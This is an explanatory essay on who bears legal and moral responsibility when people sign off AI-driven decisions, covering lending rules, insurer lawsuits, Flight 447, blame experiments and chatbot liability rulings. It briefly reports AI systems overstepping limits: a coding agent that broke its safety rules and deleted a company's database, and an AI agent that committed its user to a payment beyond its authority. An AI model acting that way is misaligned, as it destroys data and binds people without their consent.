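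Colorado's law gives firms little reason to add a human sign-off just to avoid its duties. The duties apply whenever a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person signs it off. This means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example through a score or recommendation. The deploying firm must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a meaningful human review.

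This design does little to reward careful checking before the decision, because a lender that gives every applicant a careful half-hour review has much the same duties as one that gives them 72 seconds. Colorado relies on people to complain afterwards, and firms must then offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that is open to dispute. The state also isn't planning for much enforcement at first. The act sets aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it needs an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

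The AI Act is meant to make oversight possible, whatever a firm calls its process. But a supplier could sell a system with a clear screen and an obvious override button to a lender that allows reviewers 72 seconds per file. The supplier may then have met its obligations under Article 14, and any breach would be the lender's.

### The lender under each test

Suppose the credit officer who reviews 400 files a day is properly trained and has formal power to overrule the system, and the lender records only the officer's final click.

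Under the GDPR, the lender would probably struggle to show that a person made the decision. If nearly everyone the system recommends declining is declined, the recommendation looks much like SCHUFA's score. If its only evidence is a log of clicks, the lender would find it as hard as Uber did to prove that the review was real. It would then need one of the three exceptions. The most likely is that the automated decision was necessary for the loan contract, though a court could object that other lenders use people to make these decisions.

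The officer would meet Britain's draft criteria on training and authority but might well fail the one on considering the relevant data, because 72 seconds isn't enough time to assess a self-employed applicant with three sources of income.

The British test also discourages a way of checking that the evidence suggests works better. On the rough numbers used earlier, Cheng and Cheng's design, in which the officer sees only the 40 most doubtful files, would catch more errors than having the officer review all 400. But the draft guidance would treat the other 360 decisions as solely automated, so the lender would owe those applicants the safeguards. To avoid this, the lender would have to keep sending the officer every file. The better design seems worth using even with the safeguards, especially since applicants who can contest a decision will find some of the errors that the system failed to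 flag.

California's test would probably not apply to these loans. The state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender collects from personal loan applicants. The test would apply if the lender used the same process to screen job applicants. The reviewer would then have to analyse the output along with other relevant information, and the agency's remark about necessary time would weigh against the quota.

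In Colorado, the lender has to give notice and explain each refusal, because a recommendation to decline plainly influences the decision. A notice that the lender already sends under federal credit law is enough if it also contains what Colorado requires. If an applicant asked for a meaningful review, the officer's 72 seconds wouldn't count as one. Suppose the system recommends declining 200 people a day and one in ten of them asks for a review. At twelve minutes each, those 20 reviews would take four hours, or half of a second officer's day.

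Once the AI Act's duties start to apply, the lender would have to show that the officer has the necessary competence, authority and support. A quota that leaves the officer no time to investigate is hard to reconcile with that requirement, although no court has ruled on this yet.

Planting known errors in the officer's queue would help the lender with all of these tests, because the results would show whether the officer defaults to the system's output.

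### What failing a test costs

If a sign-off fails one of these tests, the firm usually owes extra duties and may be fined if it has neglected them. The failure doesn't by itself entitle the applicant to compensation.

The GDPR lets people claim compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another 2023 case, *Österreichische Post*, that the claimant must have suffered damage because of a breach of the regulation. The applicant who paid more for a loan elsewhere would have to show that the unlawful decision caused the extra cost, which is as hard to prove as it is in a negligence claim. The drivers in Amsterdam had gone to court for information about their data, and they won access to an explanation.

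An explanation can still be valuable. An applicant who learns that the system read a salary of 52,000 as 5,200 can raise the error with the lender or a lawyer.

In Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, the firm normally gets 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act gives individuals no new right to sue. They keep their existing rights, such as claims for unlawful discrimination, and complying with the act is no defense to those claims. California's law also leaves enforcement of these rules to public authorities, and the AI Act provides for fines but contains no right to compensation.

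### Health insurers that promised a human decision

Two American lawsuits against health insurers seek damages on a different basis, the patient's contract with the insurer, which may promise that a person will decide. A rejected loan applicant has no contract with the lender.

The case against Cigna followed a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. It reported that the insurer's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had matched treatments against diagnoses and picked out the claims to reject, and the doctors then signed off the rejections in batches. The lender's credit officer spends sixty times the reported average on each decision. Cigna disputes this account and says the software is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment and doesn't use AI.

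Patients sued in federal court in California later that year. They allege that their health plans promised a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and that signing a batch of rejections doesn't keep that promise. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, who include the families of patients who have died, allege that the company used the tool's predictions to cut off care against the advice of patients' own doctors. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so this figure isn't the tool's overall error rate. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and that doctors make the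 decisions about coverage.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. The judge allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions and hadn't mentioned AI.

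Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so neither ruling established how the companies decided claims. To win damages, the patients would have to prove that they didn't get the human decision they were promised, and that they lost money or care as a result.

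## Should the person who signed off bear the blame?

Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth but not the doctors who signed off. Suing only the company is often fair as well as practical. A person who signs off deserves blame for an error that a careful person with the same file and the same amount of time would have caught. Most other errors are the fault of whoever designed the process. Experiments suggest that the public is harsher and tends to hold someone who worked with an AI system more responsible than someone who worked with a colleague.

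### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly agreed that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) specifies that a responsible person knows the facts surrounding the action, can decide freely, and has suitable alternatives.

A credit officer who reviews 400 loan files a day can use the override button on any one of them, and can spend twelve minutes on an application that looks odd. But an officer who spent twelve minutes on every file would get through only a tenth of them in a day. The officer therefore has very little control over how good the 400 decisions are as a whole.

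Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the rest, although they could have rejected that option. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

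This is slightly worrying, because it suggests that a firm can make its approvers feel responsible just by adding a second button. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". A credit officer may have a button but never have time to use it properly.

How much the officer knows depends on the error. If the system misread a salary, the officer can see that from the payslip in the file, but no single file shows that the system turns down one ethnic group more often than another. And if the applicant has a second job that nobody asked about, the file doesn't mention it.

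Ignorance isn't always an excuse. A driver who never looks in the mirror can't be excused for not seeing a cyclist, and an officer who had time to open the payslip but didn't bother is in much the same position. The case is harder when the officer had no time to check but knew that everyone else would take the sign-off to mean that a person had checked. That officer did nothing wrong in missing the error, but did help to give a false assurance. The managers who wanted the assurance are more to blame for it.

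### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

Sometimes no one, including the approver, meets all of these conditions. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and argued that machines that learn would make it common.

Matthias compares machines that learn with ordinary ones. The operator of an ordinary machine can read in the manual what it will do, and accepts responsibility for the results of running it as specified. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do and the operator can't control it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money, and nobody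 could have foreseen it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which isn't realistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Matthias says that human supervision can be impossible "for economic reasons", and this applies to the lender. Spending twelve minutes on each of 400 files would take 80 hours a day, or ten officers, and hiring them would use up most of the money the lender hoped to save. Matthias also dismisses human checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, arguing that nobody would need the software if an expert could check every diagnosis. That argument doesn't carry over to lending, because lenders employ credit officers and still want the software.

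One reply to Matthias is that somebody always made an earlier choice. Someone bought the lender's system, someone decided how much to test it, and someone set the quota. Even Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. The reply works especially well for systems that stop learning once they are in use, because a lender can test such a system on old applications before it turns anyone down. It works less well when a dozen people each made a small and fairly reasonable choice. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

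In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias treated several distinct problems as one. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to each other why something happened. In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain their decisions to the public. In an active responsibility gap, the people who could prevent harm don't realise that it's their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

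Having the credit officer's name in the log appears to close the culpability gap, since there is now someone to blame. It doesn't help the applicant who wants to know why the system returned "decline", because the officer doesn't know either. It may even widen the active responsibility gap, if the supplier's engineers and the lender's managers all assume that the officer will catch whatever they miss.

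Some philosophers think that the culpability gap doesn't matter much. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recount, Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that a bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame. We accept this as long as the engineers made the risk as low as they could and didn't impose it unfairly on a few people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while people disagree about the standard for AI. This seems right, but it's a reason to settle the standard rather than to blame the person closest to the decision.

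A different reply is that accepting a role brings a duty to answer for what happens in it, even without fault. A ship's captain has to explain a grounding that happened while the captain was asleep, whether or not blame follows. The lender is a better candidate for this duty than the officer because it chose the system, profits from it, and can find out how it works. On Matthias's own account, whoever puts a machine into operation accepts responsibility for it, and the lender put this system into operation.

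### The pilots of Flight 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens in practice when people and machines share control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

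One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009 it was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot disconnected. The Airbus also switched to a mode in which its computers no longer stopped the pilots from stalling it, which means flying at so steep an angle that the wings lose lift.

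One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick and raised the nose. A stall warning sounded. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot kept pulling back. At one point, one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled, and the Airbus controls didn't let either of them feel what the other was doing.

The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees. The angle reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

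The official French report listed the warning systems, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mostly monitor the computers. An American regulation nevertheless makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish notes that it stayed the same for decades while computers took over most of the flying.

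Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that a lower court acquitted both companies over the 2009 crash in 2023, and that both blamed pilot error. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways adds that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have dealt with the icing and the poor training sooner. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

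Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) quotes the head of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, as saying the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. The verdict came 17 years after the crash, and both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

It isn't clear how often this happens to people who approve business decisions. Elish chose a few famous accidents, and also describes one in which the operators were not made scapegoats. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about it, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised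 accident. Bad lending decisions usually come to light slowly, through complaints and audits, so the credit officer may avoid publicity, but the officer's manager will still see in the log who approved each wrong decision.

### The case for blaming approvers

There are also good reasons to blame the approver. Approvers accept the job and the salary, and other people rely on their signatures. They can refuse to sign, or complain that the quota is impossible. If every approver signs whatever arrives and then blames the process, the firm never has to fix it. And if approvers never face consequences for approving errors, they probably have little reason to check. Even Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who worry about scapegoats, accept that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm.

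Research on dishonesty also suggests that it is useful to have a person with a conscience in the process. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*, Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead have a machine report for them by giving it a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, at most 16% were honest. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which summarizes this research, adds that machines were much more willing than people to carry out fully unethical instructions.

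So a lender that replaces its loan officers with software loses some employees who would have said no. An approver could refuse in their place. But the same experiments count against blaming only the approver. People cheated most when they set a goal and left the details to the machine, and at a lender the managers are the ones who do that. A manager can ask for "higher margins" without telling anyone to overcharge a customer.

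Dell'Acqua's model of the reviewer, in which a careful check was worth 0.8 of a correct decision, gives a rough idea of how much personal stakes would help. Suppose the reviewer also suffers a penalty *P* for each error they let through. If the system is 85% accurate, accepting its recommendation is worth 0.85 − 0.15*P*, so checking becomes the better choice once *P* is more than a third of the value of a correct decision, which is a modest penalty. If the system is 98% accurate, accepting is worth 0.98 − 0.02*P*, and *P* has to be more than nine times the value of a correct decision.

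The threat of blame can get people to check a mediocre AI system, but if the system is very good, the punishment has to be far out of proportion to any single mistake to have the same effect. No penalty will make reviewers check properly if they don't have time.

Blame can also push people towards agreeing with the AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

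A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow the AI's warnings even when they look wrong. The jurors' view was reasonable, because ignoring a warning is real evidence of carelessness. But the successful loan reviewers described earlier added value by overriding the system in a few well-chosen cases. Approvers who expect to be punished for a bad override will probably make fewer good ones.

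### Whom people blame in experiments

In the first experiment in Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read about 16 crashes that happened after a self-driving car had handed control to its driver. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. It hardly changed when the scale named the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4) instead of the AI.

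These numbers don't prove a bias. In some of the stories, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so blaming the driver was sensible. There was also no comparison case in which a human handed over the wheel.

Avery's second experiment is better, and closer to business decisions. In it, 130 people read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 on an expert's recommendation, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half of the participants read that the expert was an AI, and half that it was a person. Participants blamed the judge more for following the AI. On a scale of blame from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the expert), the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert.

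Avery calls this "fumble bias" and suggests that people blame the nearest human because they don't see a machine as capable of moral wrongdoing. A third experiment, with 80 people, found that the bias can disappear. Participants who also read about research showing that handoffs set people up to fail gave an average of 49.4, against 38.3 for the others. But the text they read was fairly one-sided, and a real jury would also hear the other side's experts.

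Awad and colleagues found something similar in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed the one that made it. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the lender's case. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague. Nothing in the story showed which of the two had caused the mistake.

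Participants assigned people 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI rather than a human. They did this even when they imagined being that person. In one experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 59 when working with an AI and 48 when working with a human colleague. The gap changed little whether the team had falsified customers' finances or just mixed up file numbers. A belief that the AI had less freedom to act seemed to explain slightly less than half of the effect.

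Nyilasy and colleagues didn't register their plans in advance, and their sliders covered only the AI and the human, so participants couldn't blame the bank that employed the human. The results probably show that people shift responsibility from an AI to the human working with it, but they don't show how much responsibility people would assign to the human if they could also blame the employer.

Other recent results are less consistent. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) also found that people who follow selfish advice can shift less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, but the difference was tiny (35.7 against 37.8, where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser). In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person gave an AI the general goal of making money, or an AI gave a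 person that goal, and the recipient decided to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants mostly blamed whichever one did the hacking.

That last result suggests that the bias is weaker when it's obvious who did the harmful thing. It isn't obvious with a sign-off, because the system chose the outcome and the person approved it.

### What approvers risk in law

Most approvers are employees, and they rarely pay damages for their mistakes at work. An employee who commits a wrong is usually personally liable for it, along with the employer. But claimants generally sue the employer, which has more money and probably insurance. A credit officer, for example, may not even owe a rejected applicant a duty of care, because the applicant's loss is purely economic.

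The employer could in theory try to recover its money from the officer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed this against a lorry driver who had carelessly injured a fellow employee, his own father. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or deliberate misconduct. California goes further and requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. Someone like the credit officer realistically risks being dismissed rather than sued by the employer.

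Professionals are more exposed to personal liability. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an English court held an employed surveyor personally liable to a home buyer for a careless valuation, after the surveyor's firm had gone bankrupt and lost its insurance. When someone dies, the person overseeing the system can also face criminal charges, as did the safety driver of an Uber test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

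The clearest examples of people punished for approving an AI's work are lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who used ChatGPT wasn't licensed to practise in the federal court, so the filing was signed by a colleague, who had read none of the cases it cited. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had attached to invented opinions. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but said they must check that what they file is accurate.

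Later courts have been just as strict with people who signed without checking. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer in Wyoming used his firm's AI tool to draft a filing that contained invented cases. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two other lawyers $1,000 each for signing the filing without reading it. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), an English solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

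These penalties seem fair because the lawyers easily met both conditions. They controlled their own time and could have asked for more. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. Clients and courts also rely on a lawyer's signature because the lawyer is supposed to have checked. It would be a mistake to treat the credit officer the same way just because the officer also signed something.

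### Who could have known?

For an approver with a quota, it makes sense to ask whether a careful colleague in the same position would have caught the error. The lender can estimate this by planting files with known errors in the queue, as suggested earlier, and counting how many of its officers catch each kind.

If nine out of ten officers notice when a payslip contradicts the salary on the screen, an officer who keeps missing this could have known, and deserves some of the blame and any retraining or discipline that follows. But if only one in ten notices, the lender's process doesn't catch misread salaries, and disciplining the other nine would be pointless and unfair.

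Some errors, such as bias against a group or income missing from the file, would get past any officer. Only the lender and the supplier can look for those errors, because only they can see the results for thousands of applicants.

Some officers know that 72 seconds isn't enough and sign anyway. How much blame they deserve depends on what they would have risked by speaking up. An officer who warned a manager in writing and was told to carry on has done most of what anyone could ask, and the blame shifts to the manager. An officer who said nothing for a year because the job was easy deserves more blame, though still less than the person who set the quota. A senior underwriter who could have refused to work this way, and whose signature the lender wanted because of their professional standing, is in much the same position as the lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata*.

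## When must the firm that used the system pay?

A firm that uses an AI system usually has to compensate outsiders if it ran the system carelessly, if an employee carelessly approved the result, or if a statute or contract makes it liable even when no one was careless. Firms that blamed the software have mostly lost. But a rejected loan applicant may get nothing, because a lender can cost someone money without breaking any legal duty to them.

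### Careless choices by the firm

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, works out what care a firm owes when its staff can accept or reject an AI system's output. A business has to select, instruct and supervise its employees carefully, and Mayrhofer argues that in principle it has to do the same with its AI systems. It also has to organise how people and systems work together, which for the lender would include setting the quota of 400 files a day.

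German courts expect a firm to take any precaution that is possible and reasonable. Mayrhofer uses psychological experiments to identify the possible ones. In one, physicians diagnosing from radiological data were right about 77% of the time on their own, but only about 55% when an AI gave them wrong advice. They seemed to ignore wrong advice more often when they saw it after making their own assessment, so a firm could have reviewers write down their view first. In another, people picked out lines of equal length, which they could do alone with 98% accuracy. They still followed wrong AI advice in about 27% of the tasks, but less often when a second AI system gave the right answer.

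Mayrhofer bases the test of what is reasonable on a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose software that compares payslips with the salaries in the system would cost the lender $250 a week, and would prevent one misread salary a week that costs an applicant $2,000 in extra interest. The lender would be careless not to install it. Phoning all 400 applicants at $30 a call would cost $12,000 a day. If a day's calls prevented two such errors, saving applicants $4,000, the lender could reasonably decide not to make them.

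Mayrhofer adds that human review reduces the probability of harm only if the person assesses the case differently from the system. A reviewer who looks at the same data in the same way will make similar mistakes. That fits the evidence from the Chinese lender, whose officers did best when they had information the system lacked.

The applicant still has a poor chance of succeeding in negligence because the loss is purely economic. Germany's general negligence rule also limits claims for such losses. Someone whose health suffers because an insurer's system wrongly refused treatment has a better chance.

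### Careless approval by an employee

If the credit officer saw that the payslip contradicted the salary on the screen and clicked "confirm" anyway, the lender could have to pay for that carelessness under vicarious liability, even if it had chosen the system well. The applicant would still have to show that the officer owed them a duty of care.

Not every country has this rule. Mayrhofer explains that a German employer is liable for an employee's mistake only if the employer was also at fault, although the law presumes the employer was at fault until the employer proves otherwise. French law is stricter on employers.

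Vicarious liability for a sign-off depends on an employee's wrongdoing. The worse the conditions a firm gives its approvers, the harder it is to show that any of them did something wrong.

### Discrimination

Discrimination law largely avoids this problem. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a lender discriminates indirectly if it applies the same criteria to everyone, those criteria put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, and the lender can't justify them as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This is so even if nobody was careless or prejudiced, and a person's sign-off makes no difference if the criteria remain the same.

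An applicant with a single rejection letter will struggle to prove a pattern, so authorities with access to the lender's data are often better placed to act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, among others. No court ruled on the allegations. The federal government, by contrast, told its agencies in an April 2025 executive order to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects.

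A firm may still be liable if it bought the system from someone else. The supplier may be liable too, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* argues.

### The airline's chatbot

Firms are also responsible for much of what their software tells people. The best-known example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the airline's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. According to the website's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare, and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused, though it later admitted that the chatbot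 had used "misleading words".

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often quote it as the airline's own words.

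Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The relationship between the airline and its customer created the duty, so it didn't matter that the loss was purely financial. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

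The *Moffatt* decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal didn't examine what testing a careful airline would have done. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A firm that could show thorough testing might do better, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for companies' chatbot statements.

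A loan applicant could make a similar claim if the lender's system emailed them an approval, they turned down another offer because of it, and the lender then withdrew the approval. An applicant who gets a plain refusal hasn't relied on anything.

### Two German rulings

DLA Piper bases its suggestion partly on a German case from May 2026 about Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither has. It also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

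Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment, which sets out Aesthetify's defence. The company said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material from the company. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it had gone wrong, and that users know AI makes mistakes.

The appeal court in Hamm rejected all of this. It treated the chatbot as a tool that Aesthetify used to communicate with patients, and held the company responsible for the contractor's work. It found that Aesthetify had enough control because, after the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. Fixing an error afterwards doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen it, but the court also pointed out that patients were bound to ask about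 the doctors' qualifications, so Aesthetify should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly.

The court ordered the company to stop making the false claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June.

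The ruling against Google came two weeks later, on 28 May, from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). It concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for a certain publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never happened. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

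Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, as in an ordinary search. If so, it would be liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. It added that users could follow the links to check and knew not to trust AI blindly.

The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They had their own wording and structure, and made some claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. German courts had been lenient with search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can manage without AI summaries. The court also saw a gap like the one in the SCHUFA case. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites hadn't made the false claims.

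The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements and to pay 80% of the court costs. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it violates the order. The publisher had asked for an interim injunction, not damages. German law allows such an injunction even when the defendant wasn't at fault, so the ruling doesn't establish that a firm must compensate someone for an error it couldn't have prevented.

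Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the ruling. According to Aveliq's *Google must own its AI Overview errors court rules*, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in another case in early June, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging and thinks any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That may be right, but it's too early to call it settled.

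### Can a firm blame the machine?

California has settled part of the question by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The law was a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with that argument.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The final act expressly preserves other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of others. The lender could argue that a careful officer would also have declined the applicant, or that the supplier was mostly to blame. It would gain little by blaming its own officer,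 because it is generally liable for the officer's carelessness. The act removes one defence but creates no new liability, and the applicant still has to prove every element of the claim.

A firm could use the foreseeability defence to bring back the old excuse in another form, by saying that its system is too unpredictable for anyone to have foreseen the error. Yao discusses the reply that courts can ask whether the general type of error was foreseeable. Nobody could foresee that the system would misread one particular payslip, but every lender should know that software sometimes misreads numbers. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't settle how to divide the fault between the parties.

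Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea of AI agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at an event in Austin on 25 September. He said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed its instructions.

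A court deciding whether a firm was careless would probably consider the access the firm gave its system at least as much as the instructions it gave. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke its written safety rules and deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. Brinsa points out that the agent could do this only because it had access to a credential that allowed deletion.

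Ferguson's remarks are not law, and consumers can't sue under the FTC's main statute. The remarks also don't mean that he wants every AI company to pay for every misuse. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that a supplier isn't liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive.

### Contracts that nobody read

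A firm may also owe money because its software formed a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to do this even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms.

Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent agreed to the sponsorship at Davos, but Yao argues that Heyneman had authorised it only to arrange access to the event, not to commit to a large payment. If a human assistant had agreed to the sponsorship, the organisers would have had to show that Heyneman had given the assistant that authority or had made it look as if he had. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court might treat its messages as Heyneman's own, which would leave him worse off than if a human assistant had disobeyed him. The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event, but no court decided the case.

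It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. A contract is normally binding even if one side made a bad mistake, but the other side may lose the deal if it knew about the mistake and took advantage. When two programs make the deal, there may be no person who knew about the mistake at the time.

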